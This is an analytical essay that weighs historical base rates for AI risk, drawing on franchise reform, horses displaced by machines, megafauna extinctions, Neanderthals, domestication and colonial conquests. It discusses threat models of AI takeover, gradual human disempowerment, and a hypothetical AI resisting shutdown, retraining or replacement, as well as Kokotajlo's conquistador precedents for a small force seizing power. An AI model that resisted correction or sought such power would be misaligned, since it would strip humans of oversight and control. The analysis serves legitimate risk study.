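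Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite extended the vote because they feared revolution. A government could promise to tax the rich and help the poor, but the poor had good reason to think it would stop once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote made the promise last because they could then set taxes themselves. Income inequality in England and Wales did fall between 1871 and 1901, and taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War explains part of that rise. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, objects that Acemoglu and Robinson misread statements by Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 act, as evidence of this fear, but his objection doesn't apply to the later reforms.

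Britain took 65 years after Peterloo to give most men the vote. But Hanson calculates that if the next growth mode arrived as gradually as industry did, output could grow a millionfold within five years of the first noticeable change, which is the maximum term of a British parliament.

### If nobody needs the workers

British workers had bargaining power because employers needed their labour and the state needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of need keeps governments and markets roughly aligned with people's interests. A state that depends on skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to educate people and give them rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot. Companies mostly make things that people want, because people earn wages and spend them.

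Advanced AI could remove the need in each case by doing the work, generating the profits that governments tax, and running much of the police and the army. A government would then lose little by ignoring its citizens. This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, because companies and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't, so each would have a reason to hand over a little more control.

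Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than they are now, but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford the land, energy and food they need because AI systems outbid them, and this could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can take less notice of their citizens.

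The argument explains quite well why states granted rights, but it is less clear that people would lose those rights once the reasons for granting them were gone. Pensioners do little paid work and pose little threat of revolution, yet democracies treat them fairly well because they vote. Alaska gets much of its revenue from oil, and its voters chose to put some of it into a fund that pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. In both cases, though, people had the vote before they had to rely on it, and the police and soldiers were still human.

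Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in such scenarios every feedback makes things worse and society slides towards disaster with no meaningful opposition. He argues that real people would notice and organise, possibly before the technology arrived. British history supports him up to a point, since the weavers protested and reform followed. But strikes worked because they cost employers money, so people facing advanced AI would need to act while their strikes could still do that.

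### Working horses

Horses did much of the work in industrial economies, and for a long time machines increased the demand for them. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) reports that the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, by which time railways had crossed the continent. Then cars and tractors replaced them, and only about 3 million farm horses and mules were left by 1960. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that machines would replace human labour in the same way.

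A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in some task, namely the one at which machines beat them by the smallest margin. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses horses as evidence that this doesn't rule out permanent mass unemployment. Horses had a comparative advantage too. A passage quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* explains that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage wouldn't have paid for its feed.

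In *The race between machines and humans*, Acemoglu and Restrepo answer Leontief that people, unlike horses, can move to new and more complex tasks. This fits the past two centuries, but it is less comforting about advanced AI, which would probably learn many of the new tasks too.

*You are not a horse* offers a stronger reply. Demand for human labour would disappear only if every product lost all the human work in its supply chain. When automation makes one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, and in the past they have often chosen services that employ a lot of people. If AI took over 85 percent of the economy completely, and labour made up at least 30 percent of the value of the rest, workers would still receive at least 4.5 percent of all income (0.15 × 0.30). The article also reports the economist Philip Trammell's counter-argument that an endless variety of AI-made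 products could draw spending away from human services.

In a much larger economy, a labour share of 4.5 percent might be enough for people to live on very well, but it would give them much less bargaining power. Labour's share of American output is now around 60 percent, so a general strike would be devastating. A strike by people who produced only 4.5 percent of output would disrupt much less.

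Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, answer that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. This is surely the most important difference, but it is only as secure as the institutions behind it. The poorest half of the population owns about 5 percent of the wealth or less, owners need courts that will enforce their claims, and a revolt has much less chance against soldiers who never hesitate. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would weaken these protections.

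### Extinction, mass death and loss of power

Neither farming nor industry caused human extinction, and Britain's population grew from 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901. But two cases are weak evidence about the next one. With no extinctions in two cases, Laplace's rule gives a 25 percent risk for the next and the Jeffreys prior gives 17 percent, and these figures mostly reflect the priors.

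Industrialisation didn't cause mass death in Britain. Ireland, then part of the same kingdom, lost about a million of its roughly eight million people in the famine that began in 1845. Industry had nothing to do with the potato blight, but the richest industrial state in the world failed to feed its own subjects, most of whom had no vote. So being part of a rich and growing economy is not enough to keep people safe. Industrial states also conquered many peoples overseas, often with terrible loss of life.

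The evidence about loss of power depends on whether we expect to be like the workers or like the horses. British workers fell behind for two generations, then became richer and more politically influential than their ancestors had ever been. If AI leaves human labour in demand, their history is a reasonable guide, and it suggests a long and unfair transition that people can recover from. If AI can replace people almost everywhere, their recovery is weak evidence about our future, because it relied on bargaining power that we would no longer have.

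## The arrival of a more capable species

Cars replaced horses because people preferred cars, and the cars had no aims. Many people who fear AI picture a newcomer that does have aims and is better at achieving them than anyone already here. The closest historical precedent is our own species, which spread from Africa to one continent after another. We know roughly what happened to the animals and the other kinds of human who already lived there.

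### The gorilla argument

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival over the next hundred years depends mostly on what people do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that humans dominate animals with stronger muscles or sharper claws because of our brains. If machines surpassed us in general intelligence, he wrote, our fate would depend on them as the gorillas' fate depends on us. This dependence can be good or bad for the gorillas. Poaching and forest clearance had reduced the number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa to about 250 by 1981. By 2016 there were about 600, because other people had guarded them.

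The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he reasons that intelligence gives people power over other species, and that we will build systems more intelligent than ourselves, so we will have to keep power forever over things more powerful than we are. By power he means the ability to achieve your objectives whatever anyone else wants or does. Alan Turing raised the same worry when the field was new, telling an audience in Manchester in 1951 that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

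Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named this the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he split it into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with ours, and they will gain control of humanity's future. He defends each one separately. For instance, he expects the goals to conflict because human desires are complicated and he considers the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals inadequate.

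The animal cases are evidence mainly for the last of Ngo's claims. They can show how resident species fare once a more capable agent with different aims has arrived, but not whether AI will be such an agent. A base rate from this class is therefore conditional on the first three claims, and anyone who doubts them would need to multiply it by the probability that all three are true.

### Large mammals

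In *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions* (2008), the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky estimated that the world lost half of the species and two-thirds of the genera of mammals weighing more than 44 kilograms between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. A genus is a group of closely related species, such as the one that includes lions and tigers. So the base rate is 50 or 67 percent, depending on whether we count species or genera.

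The losses varied greatly by continent. The counts below come from Barnosky and from an earlier review by Koch and Barnosky (2006), as compiled in Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022):

| Continent | Large-mammal genera lost | Share | Modern humans arrived (years ago) | Main losses (years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 14 of 16 | 88% | 65,000–44,000 | 50,000–32,000 |
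| South America | 50 of 60 | 83% | 16,000–8,000 | 12,000–8,000 |
| North America | 34 of 47 | 72% | 20,000–12,000 | 15,600–11,500 |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 | 35% | 48,000–40,000 (Europe) | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 |
| Africa | 10 of 48 | 21% | evolved there | spread out |

Some of these genera survived elsewhere. Horses, for example, died out in the Americas but not in Eurasia.

The extinctions were most severe where humans had arrived most recently. African animals had lived beside humans and their ancestors for millions of years and had time to adapt, while the giant ground sloths of Argentina had never met anything like a human hunter. On islands that people reached later, the extinctions also came later. New Zealand's giant flightless moas survived until about 600 years ago.

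So few people could do this because very large animals breed slowly. The whole world had only about 5 million people in 8000 BC, but a herd may grow by only a few percent a year in good conditions, and hunters who take slightly more than that will eventually wipe it out. If hunting made a population of 10,000 shrink by 2 percent a year, the last animal would die after about 450 years. No hunter would have seen much change in a lifetime, and the hunters could have killed off the animals without meaning to.

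Most of the large species that survived also declined in number. Bergman and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, reconstructed the past numbers of 139 living large species from their genomes and found that 91 percent had declined. They estimate that the total number of large animals fell by 92 to 95 percent over 50,000 years.

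### The climate's share

The climate was also changing, and researchers have argued for two centuries about how much humans contributed to the extinctions. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, looked at North America between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. They roughly estimated how many large animals lived in each period from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and how many people from the number of dated traces such as hearths. The animals declined when temperatures fell, but their numbers had no consistent relation to the number of people. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had already analysed the same data with a simpler method. They linked three of the extinctions to hunting and found five others consistent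 with climate effects.

Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, rejected the population proxies themselves. Even perfect counts might show no correlation, because a small, steady number of hunters could wipe out a slow-breeding species without the two populations changing together. A missing correlation is therefore weak evidence that people were harmless.

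The global evidence makes a stronger case against climate as the cause of the extinctions. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) point out in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that large mammals had survived many earlier glacial cycles, some of them harsher than the last. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before they vanished from both. Losses were also severe in places where the climate stayed fairly stable, such as California. Only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eater weighing over a tonne survived, but small animals and plants were barely affected. A changing climate should have hurt them too, whereas hunters prefer big animals.

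There are still gaps in the evidence. Nobody has found a site in Australia where people killed these animals, and *Australia's First Peoples* (2025) removed one of the few hints of hunting there by showing that a giant kangaroo's shin bone was probably already dry or fossilised when someone cut it. On Madagascar, according to *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025), foragers arrived more than 4,000 years ago, but large-animal populations in the wetter regions collapsed only about 1,000 years ago. *Destructive by nature?* (2025) notes that two recent, sophisticated models reached opposite conclusions. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) still calls the South American evidence inconclusive.

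Svenning and colleagues seem right that people were the main cause of the losses worldwide, though perhaps not in every region. The shares in the table are best read as upper limits on the losses people caused. But even if the climate caused half of the losses in the Americas, people still removed more than a third of the genera there.

### Island birds

People also brought other animals with them. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues studied 220 islands and found in *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (2004) that a bird species was more likely to have disappeared from an island if more species of foreign predatory mammal had settled there after European colonisation. The effect was greater for birds that lived nowhere else. From their results, Freitas-Groff roughly estimates that each additional predator species raised a bird species' chance of extinction by 0.6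 percentage points, and that each additional plant-eating species didn't raise it.

The predators included rats and cats, which are not obviously cleverer than the birds. The kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, stands still when it senses danger. This worked well against eagles, which hunt by sight, but it is useless against cats, which can smell the bird. So the island cases are about unfamiliar abilities and have little to do with intelligence. They belong in this class only if we define "more capable" broadly. They do suggest that an AI could be dangerous without surpassing people at everything, since one ability that our defences weren't built for might be enough.

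### Neanderthals and Denisovans

The residents most like us were other humans. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, had brains as large as ours, used fire and hunted big game. Denisovans lived further east. Geneticists discovered them in 2010 from the DNA in a finger bone from a Siberian cave. Researchers had little more than fragments to study until 2025, when they used DNA and proteins to identify a nearly complete skull from Harbin in China as Denisovan.

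Modern humans replaced Neanderthals in Europe slowly and with setbacks. One group seems to have reached the Grotte Mandrin, a cave in southern France, about 54,000 years ago, but Neanderthals later lived there again. Other modern humans were living at Ranis in Germany by about 45,000 years ago, and their line has no known descendants today. The last Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, so the two kinds of human shared the continent for thousands of years, though not always the same valleys.

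Modern humans and Neanderthals also had children together. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa get between 1 and 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. In 2024 Leonardo Iasi and colleagues compared ancient and living people's genomes and dated most of this mixing to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. A man who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back.

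Some geneticists conclude that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals. In 2024, Liming Li, Joshua Akey and two co-authors found that modern humans had also passed genes to Neanderthals, in much earlier encounters, and that the Neanderthal population was about 20 percent smaller than earlier estimates. Akey suggests that successive waves of modern humans, the larger population, gradually absorbed the Neanderthals. But the late European Neanderthals whose genomes we have show no sign of recent modern human ancestors. If the two populations were merging, their children seem to have grown up only among modern humans, or at least only the children raised there left lasting descendants.

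Neanderthals might also have died out without modern humans. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated small populations with inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random variation in births and deaths. They found that these alone put Neanderthals at considerable risk of extinction, even if they were as intelligent as modern humans and had no competitors. But Neanderthals had survived several ice ages in small groups, so it would be quite a coincidence if they had died out from these causes just as modern humans were settling in their territory. There is little evidence that modern humans killed them. An injured rib from Shanidar Cave in Iraq may record a wound from a modern human's spear, but it is a single case. Most plausibly, the sparse Neanderthal population lost land and potential mates to the growing modern human population and was partly absorbed into it. Nobody yet knows how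 much each of these contributed.

We know even less about how the Denisovans disappeared. A rib from the Tibetan Plateau shows that some were alive at some point between 48,000 and 32,000 years ago, and a few percent of the DNA of people in Papua New Guinea comes from Denisovans, but there are too few fossils to tell when the last ones died.

Two small-bodied human species on islands in Indonesia and the Philippines also vanished, which makes at least four kinds of human lost in the last 100,000 years or so. With four disappearances in four cases, Laplace's rule gives an 83 percent chance that the next case would end the same way. But all four met the same newcomer, so this is closer to one case than to four. For one case the rule gives 67 percent, and two-thirds of the weight in that estimate is on the prior. It is also unclear how to score the Neanderthals, since none are left but a great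 many people descend from them. People can't have children with an AI, so we could not literally be absorbed through interbreeding, which is the gentlest version of the Neanderthals' fate.

### Cattle, pigeons and vultures

Most species that live near one another don't wipe each other out. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that creatures with conflicting goals often reach an equilibrium that is not catastrophic, and that the same should be true of AI. Freitas-Groff argues that there is little empirical support for competitive exclusion, the theory that two similar species can't share the same resources for long. Most newly evolved species didn't exterminate their neighbours, which counts against the theory.

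But the essay is about cases where both sides are powerful agents, and most of the animals that have flourished beside humans are not powerful. Many of them are useful to us, and measured by population, they have benefited greatly from domestication. The wild aurochs died out in 1627, but its domesticated descendants, cattle, number about 1.5 billion. There are hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves. Livestock outweigh all the world's wild mammals by more than ten to one.

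It was also a complete loss of power. Farmers decide what a cow eats, which bull fathers her calves and when she dies. Dairy cows are usually killed at about five or six, though they could live to 20. Dogs and cats generally have much better lives, but their owners still decide whether they breed. In a comfortable version of this future, people would have plenty of food and excellent medical care but no say in anything important. Even that requires the AI to find us useful or to like having us around. It might not need our labour, and whether it would be fond of us depends on the goals it ends up with.

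Rats, pigeons and gulls have done well without being useful to anyone. They live on our waste and in our buildings, and nobody manages their lives until they become a nuisance. People living in this way beside a much more powerful AI might keep more freedom than they would as pets, but they would have no protection from its side effects. In the 1990s, farmers in South Asia began giving their cattle diclofenac, a painkiller, and unintentionally poisoned the vultures that ate the carcasses. Within about fifteen years, India's most common vulture had declined by more than 99 percent.

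A weaker species can recover when the more powerful one changes its attitude. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's wolves have increased by more than 1,800 percent since the 1960s, as people became more tolerant of them. But the wolves' numbers still depend on what voters and farmers will accept.

### Chimpanzees never ruled the mice

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith objects to the gorilla argument by pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence evidently isn't enough for that kind of control. Freitas-Groff allows for this by averaging humans with other apes, which have caused no known extinctions, and this lowers the estimate. Carlsmith adds that a single human with no education or tools would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.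 Our power comes from things that large numbers of people have learned and passed on, so "intelligence" may not be the best name for it.

This refutes the simple version of the argument, in which the cleverer species always ends up in charge, but it weakens the version about advanced AI less. Chimpanzees can't accumulate science and technology, while an AI that matched people at most intellectual work could, and it would start with much of what people have already written down. Such a system would probably be past whatever threshold humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't.

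Carlsmith also notes that our control over other species has limits. We've been trying to get rid of house mice for thousands of years. But mice survive because they are small, hide well and breed quickly, and people have none of these advantages. We breed about as slowly as elephants. On the other hand, there are 8 billion of us, on every continent, and unlike the mammoths we can work out what is happening and organise against it.

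### AI doesn't eat people

The large mammals died mainly because people hunted them. Svenning and colleagues conclude that other explanations, including habitat change, disease and the dogs people brought with them, can't account for the timing of the losses or for why size mattered so much. Mammals that ate animals likewise harmed the island birds, while plant-eaters apparently did not. So the highest extinction rates in this class come from newcomers eating the residents, which an AI has no reason to do.

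Freitas-Groff replies that hunting, disease and over-harvesting are all cases of a species expanding into its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and that an AI could do the same with resources people need. It wouldn't want our food, but it might want the land and energy we use to produce it. The reply is reasonable because habitat loss is now the greatest threat to wild species, and people don't eat most of the species it threatens. But it also changes the base rate. Over the past 500 years, all human activities together have driven at most a few percent of species extinct, compared with half of the large mammals in the earlier period, so a forecaster who no longer assumes predation shouldn't keep the earlier rate. The lower figure may well rise, since many surviving species are in steep decline.

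An AI might have another motive that the hunters lacked. Mammoths couldn't have stopped humanity, but people can switch an AI off, retrain it or build a rival, so a capable agent whose goals conflicted with ours would have a reason to resist. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that seeks power with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The closest animal parallel is probably the wolf, which farmers killed to protect their sheep rather than for meat. People exterminated wolves across much of western Europe, but the species survived elsewhere.

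### Breeding a more intelligent animal

Carlsmith thinks the biggest difference is that chimpanzees had no control over how humans evolved, whereas people can steer much of the process that produces AI. They choose the training data, decide which behaviour to reward, and decide whether to release the result. Bostrom likewise counted making the first move as our one advantage.

Domestication is the nearest biological equivalent, and it went well for the breeders. People turned wolves into dogs without knowing any genetics, mostly by keeping the tamer ones. But they didn't always get what they intended. Bulldog breeders selected for flat faces and produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Russell fears a mistake of this kind with a much more capable creature. He thinks people could make an AI dangerous by failing to specify what they want completely and correctly, even if it never develops goals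 of its own. He compares this to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two.

Breeders could correct their mistakes because they remained in charge. They could stop breeding from a dog that bit people, and the dog couldn't hide its temper until selection was over. AI developers can also test a model, retrain it or withdraw it, which should make a catastrophe less likely than the fate of the mammoths would suggest. This advantage lasts only while testing reveals faults and the model can't prevent developers from correcting them. No animal has bred a species more intelligent than itself, so there is no biological data on how much to lower the base rate. Freitas-Groff weighs this advantage against the possibility that a superhuman AI would gain far more from its intelligence than any animal has, and leans slightly towards thinking that the biological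 rates are too low.

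## Contact between technologically unequal societies

When the weaker side is human, it can negotiate with the stronger side, and the stronger side can recruit part of the weaker side to fight the rest. Neither was possible between mammoths and their hunters. The usual example of such contact is the European conquest of the Americas, and the physicist Stephen Hawking made the comparison famous in a warning about aliens. In *Stephen Hawking*, an ABC News report by Heussner (2010), he predicts that a visit from aliens would go "much as when Columbus landed in America". He repeated the comparison in a 2016 documentary, according to National Geographic (2018).

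Hawking had in mind visitors who could cross interstellar space, so their advantage over us would be overwhelming. Others have used the same history to argue that an AI wouldn't need such a large advantage.

### Three conquests by small forces

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and a little over two years later the Aztec empire of several million people had fallen. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, although some of his enemies had more cannons.

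Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, discusses all three in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He argues that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. The conquerors had a tiny share of the world's resources and knew little about the places they invaded. They also fought among themselves, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo thinks their technology and political skill were better than their opponents', but not by much. He concludes that a small AI could take over in mildly favourable circumstances, perhaps without any new physical technology. The struggle might even be between groups of people, where one group with AI advisers defeats the others and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

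Kokotajlo acknowledged that he isn't a historian. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some histories and that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

He anticipated the complaint that he had cherry-picked his cases. He replied that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation couldn't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors hadn't failed many times and succeeded only a few. The first point is fair, but the shared region and generation also mean that the cases aren't independent, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés.

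The second point is wrong. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, invaded Florida in 1528. Only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland with him are known to have survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent until the 1880s. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to his Muslim competitors. In 1521, the year Cortés won, a Chinese fleet drove the Portuguese from their base at the mouth of the Pearl River.

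### The fall of Tenochtitlan

Cortés marched inland from the Gulf coast and in September 1519 reached Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs fought him for 18 days, in which he lost about a fifth of his men, and then made him their ally. In November he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, as a guest, and at some point he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. The following spring he left part of his force there and went to the coast, where he defeated Narváez and took over most of his soldiers. While he was away, his men in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned, but on 30 June 1520 the Spaniards had to flee by night. They lost hundreds of men and took refuge in Tlaxcala.

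Smallpox spread through central Mexico that autumn, and the new emperor died after less than three months in power, perhaps of the disease. In May 1521 Cortés came back with an enormous allied army and cut off the city's drinking water. The last emperor surrendered on 13 August.

Steel, horses and guns explain how a few hundred Spaniards survived against much larger armies, but not how they won. In June 1520 Cortés had all of these weapons and had just gained Narváez's soldiers, and the Aztecs still drove him out of Tenochtitlan. The weapons did matter in the siege the next year, because the city stood in a lake and Cortés controlled the water with 13 small ships that Tlaxcaltec labourers had built and that carried cannons.

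The allies supplied almost all the fighters. The historian Matthew Restall, in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), puts the Spanish share of the besieging army at less than 1 percent. Most of the rest had been subjects of the Aztecs. The allies came and went as they saw fit. After the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in late June and executed them on top of the main temple, tens of thousands of allies went home, then returned in July when the city was weakening. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcaltecs also provided food, a refuge and knowledge of the country and its ways of fighting.

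Smallpox arrived too late to explain Cortés's early successes. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* traces it from Hispaniola through Cuba to Narváez's force in 1520. By then Cortés had already allied with Tlaxcala and lived in the capital for months. Francis Brooks called the outbreak mild, but McCaa (1995) rejected this in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, and his work supports a death rate of 30 to 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks smallpox had fairly little to do with the victory, since it also killed Cortés's allies and the defenders still fought fiercely. He probably understates its effect, because the attackers could replace their dead and the besieged defenders couldn't.

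Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. He doubts that the warriors would have conquered Mexico, and concludes that the Spaniards had strategic and diplomatic cunning as well as better technology. He thinks they gained this cunning from experience, since Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean. Restall, however, as reported by ICT, a Native American news outlet, considers it a myth that superior cunning beat the Aztecs, who were accomplished diplomats themselves, and attributes their defeat to disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel.

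Restall seems right that nobody outwitted the Tlaxcaltecs in any simple sense, because they wanted to destroy the Aztec empire and they did. But they misjudged what would come next. Carballo explains that a victorious state in central Mexico normally took tribute from other cities and let them run their own affairs, whereas Spain was starting to impose direct rule. The Tlaxcaltecs had used the wrong reference class, judging a new kind of conqueror by the record of the familiar kind.

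Even so, the Spaniards didn't control Mexico in August 1521. Restall counts about a thousand of them at the end of the siege, and says that two native states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were in a position to dominate the region. Campaigns in and around the former empire lasted another 26 years. A huge native coalition destroyed the Aztec state, and the Spaniards took control of the coalition over the following decades, as more settlers came and epidemics killed most of the population. The conquest is therefore weaker evidence for a quick takeover by a tiny force than Kokotajlo suggests, but it is quite good evidence for a slower danger, in which people welcome a powerful newcomer because it helps them against an existing enemy. A government might give an AI system control of its weapons for the same reason.

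### How many people died

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Columbus came. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published regional estimates and estimated that 60.5 million people lived there in 1492, with the middle half of their results between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They estimated that the population had fallen by 90 percent, to about 6 million, by 1600.

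Other estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 run from about 8 million to 112 million, and estimates of the loss run from 40 to 95 percent. Koch and colleagues did not judge which earlier studies were better, so their figure of 60.5 million is a summary of published estimates and could share those estimates' errors. But the losses were very high in the places with the best records. The native population of the Inca heartland, for example, fell from perhaps 9 million to about 670,000 by 1620.

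No single epidemic normally kills so many. But at least eight major diseases reached the Americas, and if each one killed 30 percent of the people still alive, the share left at the end would be

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent. War, slavery and forced relocation made the epidemics worse, and so did hunger, when too few people were well enough to farm. The newcomers may not even have brought all of the diseases. Epidemics in 1545 and 1576 killed 7 to 17 million people in the Mexican highlands, and Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, attribute them to a native fever that rodents spread and drought aggravated. Geneticists have since found salmonella in people who died in the first of these epidemics, so the cause is still uncertain.

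The Spaniards didn't want this to happen, since they needed people to work for them and pay tribute. British settlers in Tasmania mainly wanted land for sheep and had little use for the people living on it. When the settlers arrived in 1803, there were between 3,000 and 15,000 Aboriginal Tasmanians. Within about thirty years violence and disease had reduced them to a few hundred, and the colonial government moved about 200 survivors to an island, where most soon died. Thousands of living people descend from Aboriginal women who had children with sealers and settlers, though Truganini, who died in 1876, was long wrongly called the last Tasmanian.

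Estimates of Australia's total Aboriginal population in 1788 range from about 300,000 to over a million. Fewer than 100,000 Aboriginal people were left by the early twentieth century, a loss of at least two-thirds and perhaps more than nine-tenths.

### States that kept their independence

For the first three centuries after Columbus, Europeans in most of Africa and Asia were traders with a few forts. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before the industrial revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, deferring to states that were too strong to fight. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of his book on the subject, points out that Western Europeans built notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease helped them more than military superiority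 did. HistoryNet judges that only the greatest European commanders, with a full army and some luck, could have won either of the two great Japanese battles of 1575 and 1600.

Even trade on nearly equal terms did grave harm to some people. On the West African coast, European companies often paid local rulers for permission to keep their forts. Those rulers kept their power, and some of them sold captives to the companies.

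The balance changed in the nineteenth century, when Europeans had steamships, quinine against malaria and much better guns. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent in Africa. A weaker side that has resisted conquest for centuries can evidently lose its independence within a few decades once the technological gap widens.

A few states adapted in time to stay independent. Four American warships arrived in Japan in 1853 to demand trade, and Japan had to accept treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. But its leaders knew how badly China had recently lost to Britain. A new government took power in 1868, hired foreign engineers and teachers, and built a modern army and navy. Japan defeated Russia in 1905 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911, when it already had colonies of its own. Siam, now Thailand, gave territory and legal privileges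 to Britain and France but kept its core territory, partly because each preferred a buffer state to a border with the other. Ethiopia's emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and destroyed an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

These states had some time to learn, and they could buy what they lacked or exploit quarrels among the stronger powers. People facing a dangerous AI might have the last two advantages, because rival AI systems could help them defend themselves. But unlike a rifle, an AI system may not work equally well for whoever buys it if its developers have misjudged its goals. A lack of time could be the bigger problem. Japan had 15 years between the arrival of the warships and the change of government, and much longer to build its forces.

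### Counting the contacts

The table shows which of the three outcomes the weaker side suffered in eight contacts. The mass-death column includes deaths from any cause connected with the contact or the rule that followed.

| Contact | Extinction | Mass death | Loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec empire and Spain, from 1519 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inca empire and Spain, from 1532 | No | Yes | Yes |
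| Beothuk of Newfoundland and European settlers, to 1829 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians and Britain, from 1803 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bengal and the East India Company, from 1757 | No | Yes | Yes, until 1947 |
| Japan and the Western powers, from 1853 | No | No | No |
| Siam, Britain and France, from 1855 | No | No | No |
| Ethiopia and Italy, from 1885 | No | Probably | Only 1936–1941 |

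Some of these scores are debatable. The Beothuk were few in number, and settlers cut them off from the coast where they fished. The last one known to outsiders died in 1829, though some Mi'kmaq families say they have Beothuk ancestors. The mass deaths in Bengal came from the famine of 1770, which a drought started and the Company's taxes made worse. Ethiopia won its war, but a cattle disease had arrived a few years earlier, probably with animals the Italians imported. By some estimates, the famine that followed killed a third of the population.

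Five of the eight lost power for generations, and one died out. These fractions depend on which cases are included. Removing Japan, Siam and Ethiopia would raise the rate for loss of power to 100 percent, while adding Ming China and a few seventeenth-century West African kingdoms would make it much lower. The table probably overstates loss of power, because famous cases tend to be dramatic and uneventful ones, such as a king collecting rent from Dutch merchants for forty years, get left out. It may understate extinction, since small peoples who vanished often left few records and no descendants to write about them.

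A better approach is to start from a complete list. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) covers 111 countries that contain 95 percent of the population outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of them, or 83 percent. Russia ruled seven of the other 19, and Japan ruled two, Taiwan and South Korea. Including those nine raises the share that lost power to 91 percent.

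This is probably the best available base rate for loss of power, but the list behind it counts a modern country once even if it covers the land of hundreds of earlier peoples. The list also omits the Beothuk, so it can't be used to estimate how often peoples died out. The rate counts any country that was colonised at some point in more than four centuries. A rate per contact or per decade would be far lower, because a state might deal with Europeans for 300 years before a European power conquered it.

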